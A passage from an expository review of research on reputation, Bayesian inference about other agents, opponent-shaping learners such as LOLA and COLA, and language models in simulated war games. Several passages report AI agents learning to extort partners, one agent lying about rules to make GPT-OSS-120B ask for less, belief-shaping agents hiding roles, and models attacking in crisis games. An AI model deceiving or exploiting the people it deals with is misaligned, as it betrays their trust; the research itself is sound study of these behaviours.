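In another set of simulations, no two players met more than once, so nobody could reward or punish a partner directly. Instead, players judged one another by watching how they treated others. When everyone could see every act, cooperation survived accident rates above 20 percent. It was much more fragile when observers sometimes misread what they saw, and selfish players outcompeted everyone else once observation errors reached 7.5 percent.

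Misreading an action can damage more reputations than an accident does, because observers then disagree about what happened. If C fails to help D by accident, all the observers see the same refusal. They lower their opinion of C, and they understand why others then refuse to help C. But suppose that C does help D and only B sees a refusal. B now thinks C is selfish and declines to help C. The other observers, who still think well of C, take B's refusal for selfishness and stop helping B. B considers its own refusal justified, so it sees their behaviour as unprovoked and thinks less of them too.

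Reasoning about errors can reduce cooperation. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, modelled observers who know the rates of accidents and observation errors, and the share of people with good reputations. The observers use Bayes' rule to estimate whether a person who seems to have refused help meant to refuse. In most cases, this reasoning produced less cooperation than taking every act at face value.

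Morsky and colleagues found that their model often settled on a mixture of discriminating players and permanent defectors, whereas in earlier models without Bayesian reasoning, discriminating players coexisted with unconditional cooperators. Their formula suggests a reason. Suppose accidents and observation errors each occur 1 percent of the time, so a good person who intends to help appears to refuse about 2 percent of the time. If 90 percent of people are good, someone seen refusing a deserving recipient still has about a 15 percent chance of being good. If only half of people are good, the chance is 2 percent. Observers therefore excuse apparent refusals most readily in a cooperative population, where a habitual defector has the most people to exploit.

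The main exception was a norm called Scoring, under which helping is always good and refusing is always bad, whoever the recipient is. Without Bayesian reasoning, errors gradually ruin cooperators' reputations under this norm until everyone defects. Allowing for errors slows this process and can sustain cooperation. Morsky and colleagues also gave observers a false belief about how many people are good. Overestimating the number generally reduced cooperation, because discriminating players helped too many defectors, while slightly underestimating it sometimes increased cooperation.

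Morsky's disagreement with Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues may come largely from what the observers remember. Morsky's observers judge each act against the average reputation in the population, so someone who refuses ten times gets the same benefit of the doubt each time. The Reciprocator adds up evidence about each individual, so it soon stops attributing a habitual defector's refusals to error. Knowing that errors happen seems to be much more useful to an agent that also keeps a record of each individual's behavior.

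### When the true type is not on the list

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave each Reciprocator in their simulations a list of every type in the population. An agent outside a simulation has to guess which types exist. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, studied what happens when that guess is right and when it is wrong. In their framework, a type is any complete rule that turns the history of play into probabilities for the next action. The agent starts with a list of types, updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule, and chooses the action with the highest expected total payoff.

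If the other agent has one fixed type, and the agent's list of possible types gives that type a probability above zero, the agent's predictions eventually become correct. Albrecht and colleagues derived this result by extending a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. But the agent can predict correctly without having identified the type. In one of their examples, the other player cooperates as long as the agent does. When the agent defects, the player switches to permanent defection with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. If the agent defects once and the player immediately switches, the agent raises its probability for the harsher type from 0.5 to 0.83. Both types behave identically after that, so the agent can predict every move but will never learn which type it faces.

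The usual method can fail completely if the type changes. For example, A's patrol ship might have two captains who are on duty on randomly chosen days, one always peaceful and the other always hostile, while B assumes it has only one. After one peaceful day and one hostile day, neither type fits the record, and B's formula gives both a probability of zero. Albrecht and colleagues propose adding the probabilities of each day's action under each type, instead of multiplying them. This works for the two captains but can mislead in other cases. If a player always chooses the same action, and the alternative on the list is a player who chooses it half the time, adding leaves the true type's probability at two thirds, whereas multiplying would raise it towards 1.

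When the list leaves out the true type, the agent may still succeed. Suppose its task is to choose the same action as a player who alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent's list contains two wrong types, one that always goes right and one that repeats the sequence left, right, right. Both predict "right" in the second round, so the agent chooses right and completes the task. But if the only type on its list alternates starting with *right*, the agent chooses the wrong action in every round, each time expecting to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call a list "critical" if it can make an agent keep failing in this way.

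They prove several conditions under which wrong types do no harm. The strongest compares the agent with an ideal one that knows the true types. If the two processes move through equivalent situations with the same probabilities, both agents are equally likely to finish the task within any given time. As in Stein's one-shot games, a false belief is harmless if it doesn't change what matters about the agent's behaviour. Engineers can check this condition automatically, but only if they know the true types. A practical safeguard is to include on the list a type that learns from the other agent's behaviour, so that at least one prediction improves over time.

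### Why first beliefs can matter after the agent learns the truth

The starting probabilities an agent assigns to another agent's possible types can matter even when the true type is among them. In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* (2015), Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy compared ten ways of setting these probabilities in the 78 distinct two-by-two games. They gave the agent a list of ten types, one of them correct. The agent often identified the correct type within 3 to 5 rounds, and usually within 20, but the starting probabilities could still affect its long-run average payoff, in some cases over thousands of rounds.

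An agent's first beliefs can have a lasting effect because they determine its opening moves, and the other player adapts to those moves. By the time the agent has learned the other player's type, the relationship may already have taken a worse course. An agent that plans far enough ahead can see this and steer the other player back to a better one. Planning only somewhat further ahead can make the effect larger, because the agent then bases its opening moves on differences between types that a short-sighted agent would ignore.

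The researchers tested starting probabilities that favoured the types against which the agent could earn most, although nothing made those types more likely. The agent consistently earned more than when it treated all types as equally likely. Favouring types that would do well for themselves raised the other player's payoff and the players' combined payoff. Concentrating the probability on a random half of the types had no consistent effect. Optimistic starting probabilities lead an agent to act in ways that bring about the good outcome if it is possible, and if they are wrong, the agent learns this within a few rounds. This approach assumes that mistakes in those rounds do little harm, which might not be true for two navies in a strait.

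### False beliefs that behaviour never tests

Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list with one another, so the probability of a wrong type can approach 1 if it fits slightly better than the rest. Albrecht and colleagues therefore designed a test of whether a type fits at all. During the interaction, the agent uses the type to simulate sequences of actions. It scores how well these and the real actions match the type's predictions, and rejects the type if the real actions' score would be very unusual for that type.

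The researchers ran the test on 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, in which players ignored one another and chose actions at random from changing probabilities. With well-chosen scores, the test accepted true types and rejected false ones with close to 100 percent accuracy. When players responded to each other, it often failed to reject false types, because a false type might differ from the true one only in how it would respond to an action that the agent never took. Making the agent act at random provoked more kinds of response, and the test detected more errors.

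A false belief can survive indefinitely if the agent never takes the action that would expose it. In the earlier game, where a player can give up 1 so that the other gains 3, suppose that A plays tit-for-tat, starting with a gift. B cares only about its own payoff but plans ahead. B assumes that A is either selfish or an altruist, with equal probability. Neither type would respond to B's gifts, so B has no reason to give and always keeps. A gives once and then copies B's refusals. At an accident rate of 5 percent, B's probability that A is selfish is 0.05 after the gift, 0.5 after A's first refusal, 0.95 after the second and above 0.99 after the third.

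From then on, B predicts A's behaviour as well as the accidents allow, and the statistical test would detect no error. Yet B is mistaken about A. Each player would have gained 2 per exchange if B had given each time, but now they gain nothing. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens but may be wrong about what *would* happen if somebody acted differently. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's true strategy. B's strategy here is not, because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to give. Albrecht and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Eddie Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine that players who learn from different starting beliefs may end up in a self-confirming equilibrium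 that is not a Nash equilibrium.

Accidental gifts can help here by showing B how A responds. If B initially gives tit-for-tat a probability of just 1 percent, then gives by accident and A returns the gift, the probability rises to 16 percent. A second such exchange raises it to 78 percent. B can also test A on purpose. If B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A plays tit-for-tat, one gift has a 90 percent chance of losing 1, but it could start a series of exchanges worth 2 each. The test is worth making if at least five exchanges remain. But if tit-for-tat is not on B's list, B will dismiss each returned gift as an accident or a sign of altruism, and will never see a reason to experiment. Albrecht and colleagues note that their agent automatically accounts for the value of such information, provided that the true type is on its list.

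An agent can also misplace its trust and never test it. In the earlier example of the player who may switch to permanent defection, an agent that always cooperates never learns how harshly that player would punish defection. Not knowing this harms the agent only if it later defects, on purpose or by accident.

### Inferring preferences with the wrong model of behaviour

A list of types is a crude description of what someone wants. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring an agent's preferences from its actions, as a numerical reward for each outcome. Researchers mostly study it as a way for machines to learn what people want, but one agent could use it to read a rival. It requires an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) write that the most common assumptions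 include perfect rationality and Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational agent is more likely to pick better options but doesn't always do so. They argue that no model of human behaviour will ever be entirely free of error.

A simple calculation shows how such errors can grow. Under Boltzmann rationality with two options, the difference in reward is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better one. An agent that picks it 99 percent of the time has log odds of about 4.6, compared with 6.9 at 99.9 percent. An observer who records 99.9 percent instead of 99 will overestimate the strength of the preference by half. Near 50 percent, an error of the same size would barely change the estimate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to determine exactly which wrong assumptions each behavioural model can tolerate, and their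 later paper also analyses small distortions of the observed behaviour.

An observer with a wrong model of how another agent makes decisions can mistake the order of that agent's preferences, not just their strength. Suppose that two states, A and B, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A would prefer lasting mutual cooperation to lasting mutual defection, but it keeps defecting because its government thinks no further than the next election. B assumes that A plans for the long term. On that assumption, A's behaviour makes sense only if A prefers mutual defection, so B concludes that the game is deadlock and gives up on negotiation. B's observations and calculations are correct, but its model of how A decides is wrong. With the right model, B might have offered A a deal with immediate benefits.

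Experiments support the concern about short-sightedness. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming Boltzmann rationality when a simulated person was short-sighted led to very poor inferences, including in a driving task. In many cases, an observer that knew the kind of irrationality did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, even if it misjudged the degree.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, identified conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behaviour. Under those conditions, a more accurate model guarantees a lower maximum error in the inferred reward.

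### Bayesian tit-for-tat

An agent can also infer how its opponent behaves without inferring its preferences. Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023) studied one such player, Bayesian tit-for-tat, in *Inferring to C or not to C*. It assumes that its opponent cooperates with one fixed probability after a cooperation and another after a defection. It starts by treating all pairs of probabilities as equally likely and updates its estimate after every round. It then adopts the most probable pair as its own strategy, whereas ordinary tit-for-tat copies only the opponent's last move.

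Patra and colleagues found that a population of such players could resist invasion by many opponents with fixed probabilities. The best use of the inferred strategy depended on the benefit of cooperation relative to its cost. When the benefit was only twice the cost, a version that cooperated less than it expected its opponent to could resist more kinds of invader. A more generous version did better when the benefit was ten times the cost.

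In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025), Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty added a shared resource that any defection could deplete. Introducing the Bayesian player raised cooperation and kept the resource in good condition more often. But the researchers left out strategies that always cooperate or play ordinary tit-for-tat while the resource is plentiful. The Bayesian player can lose to unconditional cooperators, who may then lose to permanent defectors.

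It does poorly against itself. Each player begins by cooperating or defecting with equal probability. If both defect, each concludes that the other is most likely a permanent defector and becomes one itself. If both cooperate, they become permanent cooperators by the same logic. The 2023 paper roughly estimates that two such players earn on average only half what they would earn from steady cooperation. Neither player is hostile at the start, even when both defect, but their beliefs about each other become true as soon as both act on them. Patra and colleagues point out that two Bayesian players have no true strategy to discover in each other, because each keeps changing its own in response to what it observes.

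## Reinforcement learners that misjudge how the other agent learns

Like Bayesian tit-for-tat players, many reinforcement learners treat a changing opponent as if it were fixed. A naive learner adjusts its policy in the direction that would raise its own payoff if the other agent's policy stayed the same. When two naive learners train together, this assumption is false for both, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma they usually end up defecting.

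*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, a method that makes a more realistic assumption. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is a naive learner and chooses its own policy partly to steer what the other learns. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. This shared error leads them to cooperate in one well-known game and causes both a needless loss in another.

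### The update rule

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine A's and B's policies, such as the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. Let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total payoffs. If A is naive, it changes θ₁ by

δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁,

where δ is the size of its step. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after B has taken one naive step of its own:

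Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here η is the look-ahead rate, the step size that A expects B to use. For small steps, A's new objective is roughly V₁ + Δθ₂ ∂V₁/∂θ₂. Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to θ₁, treating ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as a constant, so A changes θ₁ by

δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the naive step. The second is the product of A's gain from a shift in B's policy and the effect of A's policy on the direction of that shift. A LOLA agent will therefore give up some payoff now if this teaches B to behave in a way that benefits A.

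### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In Foerster and colleagues' version of the game, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

Suppose A is more likely to cooperate after B has cooperated than after B has defected, and let *r* be the difference between the two probabilities. If B looks one round ahead, cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 now and raises its next payoff by 2*r* on average, so B gains from cooperating only if *r* is above one half. When policies start at random, *r* is close to zero on average. Two naive learners therefore both move towards defection, and neither has a reason to raise its own *r*. A LOLA agent does, because a higher *r* makes B learn to cooperate, and A gains 2 each time B cooperates. When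 both agents do this, they end up close to tit-for-tat.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times. When the agents could calculate their gradients exactly, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time and averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, while naive learners played it 20.8 percent of the time and averaged −1.98. When LOLA agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, they played tit-for-tat 66.4 percent of the time and averaged −1.17.

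A further experiment paired different kinds of learner. It included a "second-order" LOLA agent, which assumes that the other is an ordinary LOLA agent.

| A | B | Whose assumption about the other is true | A's payoff per round | B's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | Neither | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | A's | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | Neither | −1.04 | −1.04 |
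| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | B's | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Both players do best when they are LOLA agents that misjudge each other. If B instead assumes correctly how A learns, both do slightly worse. Two naive learners also misjudge each other but get the worst result in the table, so false assumptions alone don't produce cooperation. A LOLA agent is wrong about how the other agent learns, but it correctly assumes that the other agent does learn and that this learning depends on how the other agent is treated.

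A wrong estimate of the other agent's current policy is less helpful. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, about 80 percent of the coins they took were their own colour. When they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60 percent.

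The size of the error also matters. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, varied how many naive learning steps a LOLA agent expects the other agent to take. The imagined learner starts from the other agent's real policy, so it still resembles the real agent after a few steps, and in that case the agents cooperated. After many steps it differed greatly from the real agent, and both agents adopted extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the other player but keeps the larger share of the gains. A policy produced with 20 steps did extort a new naive learner trained against it. Two such policies only hurt each other, because each expects the other to be a naive learner it can extort.

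### Arrogance in the tandem game

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, designed a game in which LOLA's assumption does harm. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces *x* and *y*. They want their forces to cancel out, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to minimise, are

L₁ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and L₂ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*.

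As A increases *x*, its loss changes at the rate 2*s* − 2, where *s* = *x* + *y*. The same holds for B and *y*. Two naive learners therefore stop changing *x* and *y* when *s* = 1. If they contribute equally, each has a loss of 1 − 1 = 0.

Now let both use LOLA with look-ahead rate *a*. A expects B to change *y* by −*a*(2*s* − 2), easing off whenever *s* is above 1. A's loss changes by 2*s* for each unit of *y*, so A minimises

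*s*² − 2*x* − 2*as*(2*s* − 2) = *s*² − 2*x* − 4*a*(*s*² − *s*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

2*s* − 2 − 4*a*(2*s* − 1) = 0, so *s* = (1 − 2*a*)/(1 − 4*a*).

B makes the same calculation. At *a* = 0.1 they settle at *s* = 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. If they contribute equally, each loses (4/3)² − 4/3 = 4/9, or about 0.44, although a loss of 0 was possible. Letcher and colleagues derive the same formula and report an average loss of 4/9 in 300 training runs.

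Their version of LOLA keeps a term that Foerster and colleagues dropped when they treated ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as a constant. The original rule, which lacks that term, also overshoots. Its resting point is 1/(1 − 2*a*), which is 1.25 at *a* = 0.1, and each agent loses about 0.31 there.

Each agent's loss grows quickly with the look-ahead rate *a*. At *a* = 0.2, *s* is 3 and each agent loses 6. The resting point is above 1 only when *a* is between 0 and 0.25, not for every positive *a* as Letcher and colleagues state. At 0.25 and above, the agents never settle and push harder without limit.

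Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Each agent accelerates because it expects the other to give way. At *s* = 1.33, a naive B would reduce *y* by about 0.067 in its next step. A relies on such a reduction at every step, but it never happens. When one stag-hunt player wrongly mistrusts another, the resulting defection seems to confirm its belief, whereas a LOLA agent's prediction keeps failing. The agent still cannot correct the error because the assumption is part of its update rule.

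If B really is naive, A benefits from assuming so. At *a* = 0.1, *s* settles at 1.125, but A keeps raising *x* by 0.025 per step while B lowers *y* by the same amount. A's loss falls by 0.05 per step indefinitely, and B's rises at the same rate. Each agent would therefore like to be the only one steering the other, just as each driver in the game of chicken would like to be the only one who doesn't swerve.

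The two games give an agent different ways to influence the other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, A can reward B for cooperating by making its own cooperation depend on B's. In the tandem game, a rider controls a single force and can't make it depend on what the other rider has done, so it can influence the other only by pushing.

### Two attempts at a correction

Letcher and colleagues began with an older method that they call LookAhead. A LookAhead agent also predicts that the other agent will take a naive step, but it doesn't try to influence that step. Two LookAhead agents can stay at *s* = 1 in the tandem game, but they mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

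Letcher and colleagues' own method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), adds LOLA's steering term to LookAhead with a weight *p* between 0 and 1. The agent lowers *p* if steering would pull it too strongly against LookAhead's direction, and reduces *p* towards zero as it nears a point where naive learners would stop. In the tandem game, SOS agents averaged a loss of 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, they mostly played tit-for-tat and did as well as LOLA agents. Letcher and colleagues also proved that SOS converges to stable resting points if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. But an SOS agent still falsely assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, and only steers less when steering is likely to do harm.

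Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, tried to correct the assumption itself. One approach is to have a second-order agent model a first-order one, a third-order agent model a second-order one, and so on. If this process converges, the agents' models of each other become consistent. In the tandem game with *a* = 1, however, the predicted steps grow without limit. COLA avoids the regress by training two neural networks, one for each agent's update rule, until each rule is the right way to influence an agent that uses the other.

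Researchers had suspected that LOLA's arrogance came from its false view of the other agent, but Willi and colleagues proved that consistency does not eliminate it. When both agents use the same linear rule and *a* = 0.1, the stable consistent solution is at *s* ≈ 1.17, where each agent loses 0.20 if they contribute equally. Knowing the other's true learning rule therefore removes only about half of the loss.

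The rest seems to come from a second false assumption, about timing. Letcher and colleagues point out that the other agent can't see A's new policy until the next step. A COLA agent knows the other's learning rule but still acts as if the other's current step will respond to its own. LookAhead drops this assumption, which is enough to solve the tandem game even though it still treats the other agent as naive. But the timing assumption also gives agents a reason to reciprocate in the prisoner's dilemma, where LookAhead agents mostly defect.

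COLA had some success in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma with a high look-ahead rate, its agents learned a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat and earned close to the highest possible total, although the trained rules were less consistent than in other games. At low rates, every method Willi and colleagues tested led to defection. In their ultimatum game, one player proposes to split $10 either equally or 8 to 2, and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. At a high look-ahead rate, only COLA reliably reached the equal split. In chicken, SOS agents crashed at high rates, as did LOLA agents that used the small-step approximation, while COLA agents swerved. LOLA agents without the approximation also swerved, so the false assumption alone doesn't explain the crashes.

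### What newer methods assume

Recent methods need less information about the other agent but still rely on assumptions about it. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents with memories long enough to track how another agent changes over many games. These agents don't need to know the other's policy or learning rule. They learned to extort naive learners. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated.

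Learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other only if their training group also contained naive learners. They did so partly by exploiting these learners. A group made up entirely of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because no agent could watch another learn and discover that its own behaviour influenced what the other learned.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that the naive learners were unnecessary. They trained agents on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the moves and adapt during the game. An opponent can steer an agent that adapts to it, and the learning agents' attempts to extort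 each other again ended in cooperation.

When Weis and colleagues told the learning agents whom they were facing, including the exact strategy of each fixed opponent, the agents ended up defecting against each other. They also defected when they trained only against another learning agent. In both cases the agents did not need to work out what kind of opponent they had, so they never became adaptable enough to be steered. Uncertainty was useful here because it forced the agents to attend to how their opponent behaved. The experiment covered only the prisoner's dilemma and small networks.

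Naive training affects language models similarly. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and both ended up defecting. They then replaced one with a "shaper", which saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after its partner had updated several times. The shaper learned to exploit its partner in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and to guide it towards cooperation in the stag hunt. The partner in these tests was a naive learner, the kind of opponent the shaper's training had prepared it for.

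*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) uses a method called Advantage Alignment, which assumes that the other agent is more likely to choose actions with higher long-run value for itself, according to a fixed formula. If an agent has recently done well, the method reinforces actions that help the other agent, and if it has done badly, actions that hurt the other agent. This is close to building reciprocity into the training rule. Training requires data on how much better or worse than expected each action turned out for the other agent, but the trained model needs no private information about the other agent when it plays.

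With this method, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B model averaged 2.96 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.0 when the researchers removed the reciprocity term. Piche and colleagues also designed a game in which two players exchange messages about how much each values a set of coins, then divide them. Agents trained with the method earned 41.6 per round with each other, compared with 27.5 for pairs of naively trained agents and 49.9 for pairs trained to maximise their joint reward. Against naively trained agents, they lost slightly, 26.2 to 30.0, while agents trained for joint reward lost 17.5 to 50.6. But two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and the one attempt to apply the method to another model family failed in all three runs.

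The coin game also shows how a model can be misled about another's preferences. In each round, both players draw rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values the coins ten times as much as the other does. Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for less. A new agent trained the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent found no such weakness and learned to cooperate.

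An agent can also try to steer the other agent's beliefs rather than its learning. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026), agents play games such as Avalon, in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side. Each agent assumes that observers update their beliefs about its role by Bayes' rule, and it chooses actions that lead to beliefs that benefit it. It can therefore reveal its role to allies or hide it from enemies without being told to do either. The agents outperformed both a standard reinforcement learner and an earlier method that always rewards deception, with the largest gains in mixed-motive games.

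This method depends on knowing what the observers saw. In the simpler version, the agent uses its own view in place of theirs, so it can't notice when an observer has misread one of its actions. In more complex games, the agent learns to estimate their view. Sane and colleagues show that errors in this estimate carry through each further step the agent looks ahead, so planning further ahead requires a more accurate estimate.

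The assumptions about the other agent are hardest to find in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, where Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to serve as an agent's learning rule. Once deployed, the rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs, not the other agent's policy, rewards or learning rule. In tournaments covering the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt and two other games, it had the highest average score, and it also scored highest when playing against itself. The method has no equation describing the other agent, so its assumptions come from the opponents used in training. The basic rule trained against copies of itself 40 percent of the time, naive learners 40 percent, and players that nearly always chose the same action 20 percent. Lee and colleagues later added opponents trained specifically to exploit the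 rule.

In theory, agents could instead predict themselves as well as others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that idealised agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of each other. No real system can fully carry out the reasoning this requires, so the result describes a standard to aim for.

### Unfamiliar partners

An agent whose assumptions come from its training partners may misread anyone who behaves differently. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues studied this in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), using a game with no conflict of interest. Three agents share a reward for covering three landmarks, one each, without colliding. The researchers trained a simple linear decoder on the activity inside one agent's network to predict which landmark another agent would end up covering.

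The decoder was right 50 to 70 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent by chance. It did better with the network's first hidden layer than with the agent's raw observations, so the network had made information about its partners' goals more explicit. These agents had trained with their positions shuffled before each game, which stopped them from relying on a particular partner's habits.

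Under ordinary training, the agents developed strong habits. In one run, the third agent covered the same landmark in 99 percent of successful games. A decoder could predict its goal almost perfectly by always giving the same answer, so the decoder's accuracy would not show whether the other agents could read its intentions.

Matiisen and colleagues then paired each of these agents with two unfamiliar partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks. With its usual partners, the group covered all three landmarks in 48 percent of games. With the new ones, it succeeded in 65 to 78 percent of games if the free landmark was the trained agent's favourite, but in only 2 to 5 percent if the agent had rarely covered it before. The new partners' intentions were very easy to read. The trained agent failed because it had learned a division of labour that suited its old partners, and it didn't adjust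 when the new ones divided the landmarks differently.

The agents that shuffled positions succeeded about equally often with familiar and unfamiliar partners. Training each agent with several versions of its partners improved results among trained agents but didn't close the gap with unfamiliar ones. Variety among training partners therefore helps only if it breaks the habits that would mislead the agent later. The study used small networks and a single task, and it didn't test whether the agents acted on the information the decoder found. Decoding a partner's goal from an agent's network doesn't show that the agent will respond to that goal correctly.

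The risk is greater when interests conflict. In the landmark game, an agent that misreads a stranger leaves a landmark uncovered. In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, it may defect, and a stranger that is also learning may learn to defect in return. Weis and colleagues' agents should cope better than most, because they trained against thousands of strategies and had to infer each one from its moves. But those strategies were fixed and responded only to the previous round, so they didn't include a partner that waits for a second defection before retaliating, as many people do.

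## Language models in simulated security crises

Reinforcement learners base their assumptions about other agents on their training partners. Language models have trained on many texts about war and deterrence, so they may expect hostility from an opponent that has not yet acted. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) put four models through a very simple crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave three models much longer nuclear crises and recorded what each expected its opponent to do. Conflict was common in both studies, but much of it did not depend on misreading the opponent.

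### Attack or do nothing

In Chupilkin's basic game, two copies of the same model simultaneously choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ends the game. The prompt gives only the order of the payoffs, which matches the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection and doing nothing as cooperation. Games last at most ten periods, but the agents aren't told this.

Three other versions each changed one thing. One added a third agent, one told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, and one let them send public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the share of games that ended in war, meaning at least one agent attacked.

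| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known length | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81% | 100% | 42.5% |

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in period 1, before either agent had done anything that the other could misread. The agents could not misread each other's actions in later periods either, because the game continued only if both had held back. The wars must therefore have come from prior mistrust or from how the models understood the payoffs.

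The prompt doesn't say whether payoffs add up over time. If only a single outcome counts, attacking is a dominant strategy, so an agent will attack whatever it expects the other to do. If payoffs add up, mistrust can change the choice. Suppose the ranks are amounts, so that a peaceful period is worth 3, and the other agent attacks at once with probability *q* and otherwise stays peaceful for ten periods. Doing nothing then earns 30(1 − *q*) + *q*, while attacking at once earns 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, so doing nothing is better unless *q* is above about 0.96. If the agent expects the game to last only two periods, the threshold falls to two thirds.

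GPT-5 wrote in one game that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is true whatever the other agent intends. Sonnet wrote that a long run of peaceful periods was worth more than one large gain. The two models could have behaved in these opposite ways even if they agreed on how likely the other side was to attack. Their written reasons are weak evidence of what produced the choice, because the required format put the action before the reasoning.

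In 25 of the 52 wars, only one agent attacked. If that agent attacked out of fear, its fear was mistaken, because the other agent had chosen peace in the same period. But it may have attacked to get the highest payoff, which would not require a mistaken belief.

Conflict was more likely when the agents had more accurate information about the game. When they knew its true length, every game ended in war, including all 20 of Sonnet's. Many agents reasoned backward from the last period, as Dafoe and colleagues describe, and 60 of the 80 wars began in period 1.

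War was more common with three agents partly because any one of them could start it by attacking. If each agent had attacked as often as in the basic game, the average war rate would still have risen from 65 to about 71 percent. The observed rate was 81 percent, and most of the remaining difference came from Sonnet.

Letting agents send messages reduced the war rate to 42.5 percent, but the whole reduction came before any agent had read a message. Agents could read each other's messages only from the next period on, yet the number of wars that began in period 1 fell from 51 to 33. Only one war began later in each version. So the messages apparently didn't work by giving agents information about each other. Agents may have expected more cooperation from a partner they could talk to, or they may have inferred from the mention of communication that cooperation was the aim.

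Messages mainly prevented wars in which both sides attacked. These fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided wars went from 25 to 27. Some agents also used messages to make rules. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that either side should announce an attack a round in advance, which would rule out surprise. Such a rule might help keep the peace in a harder game, but in this one, even without messages, peace almost always continued if it lasted through the first period.

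### A longer crisis with recorded forecasts

Payne's tournament used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

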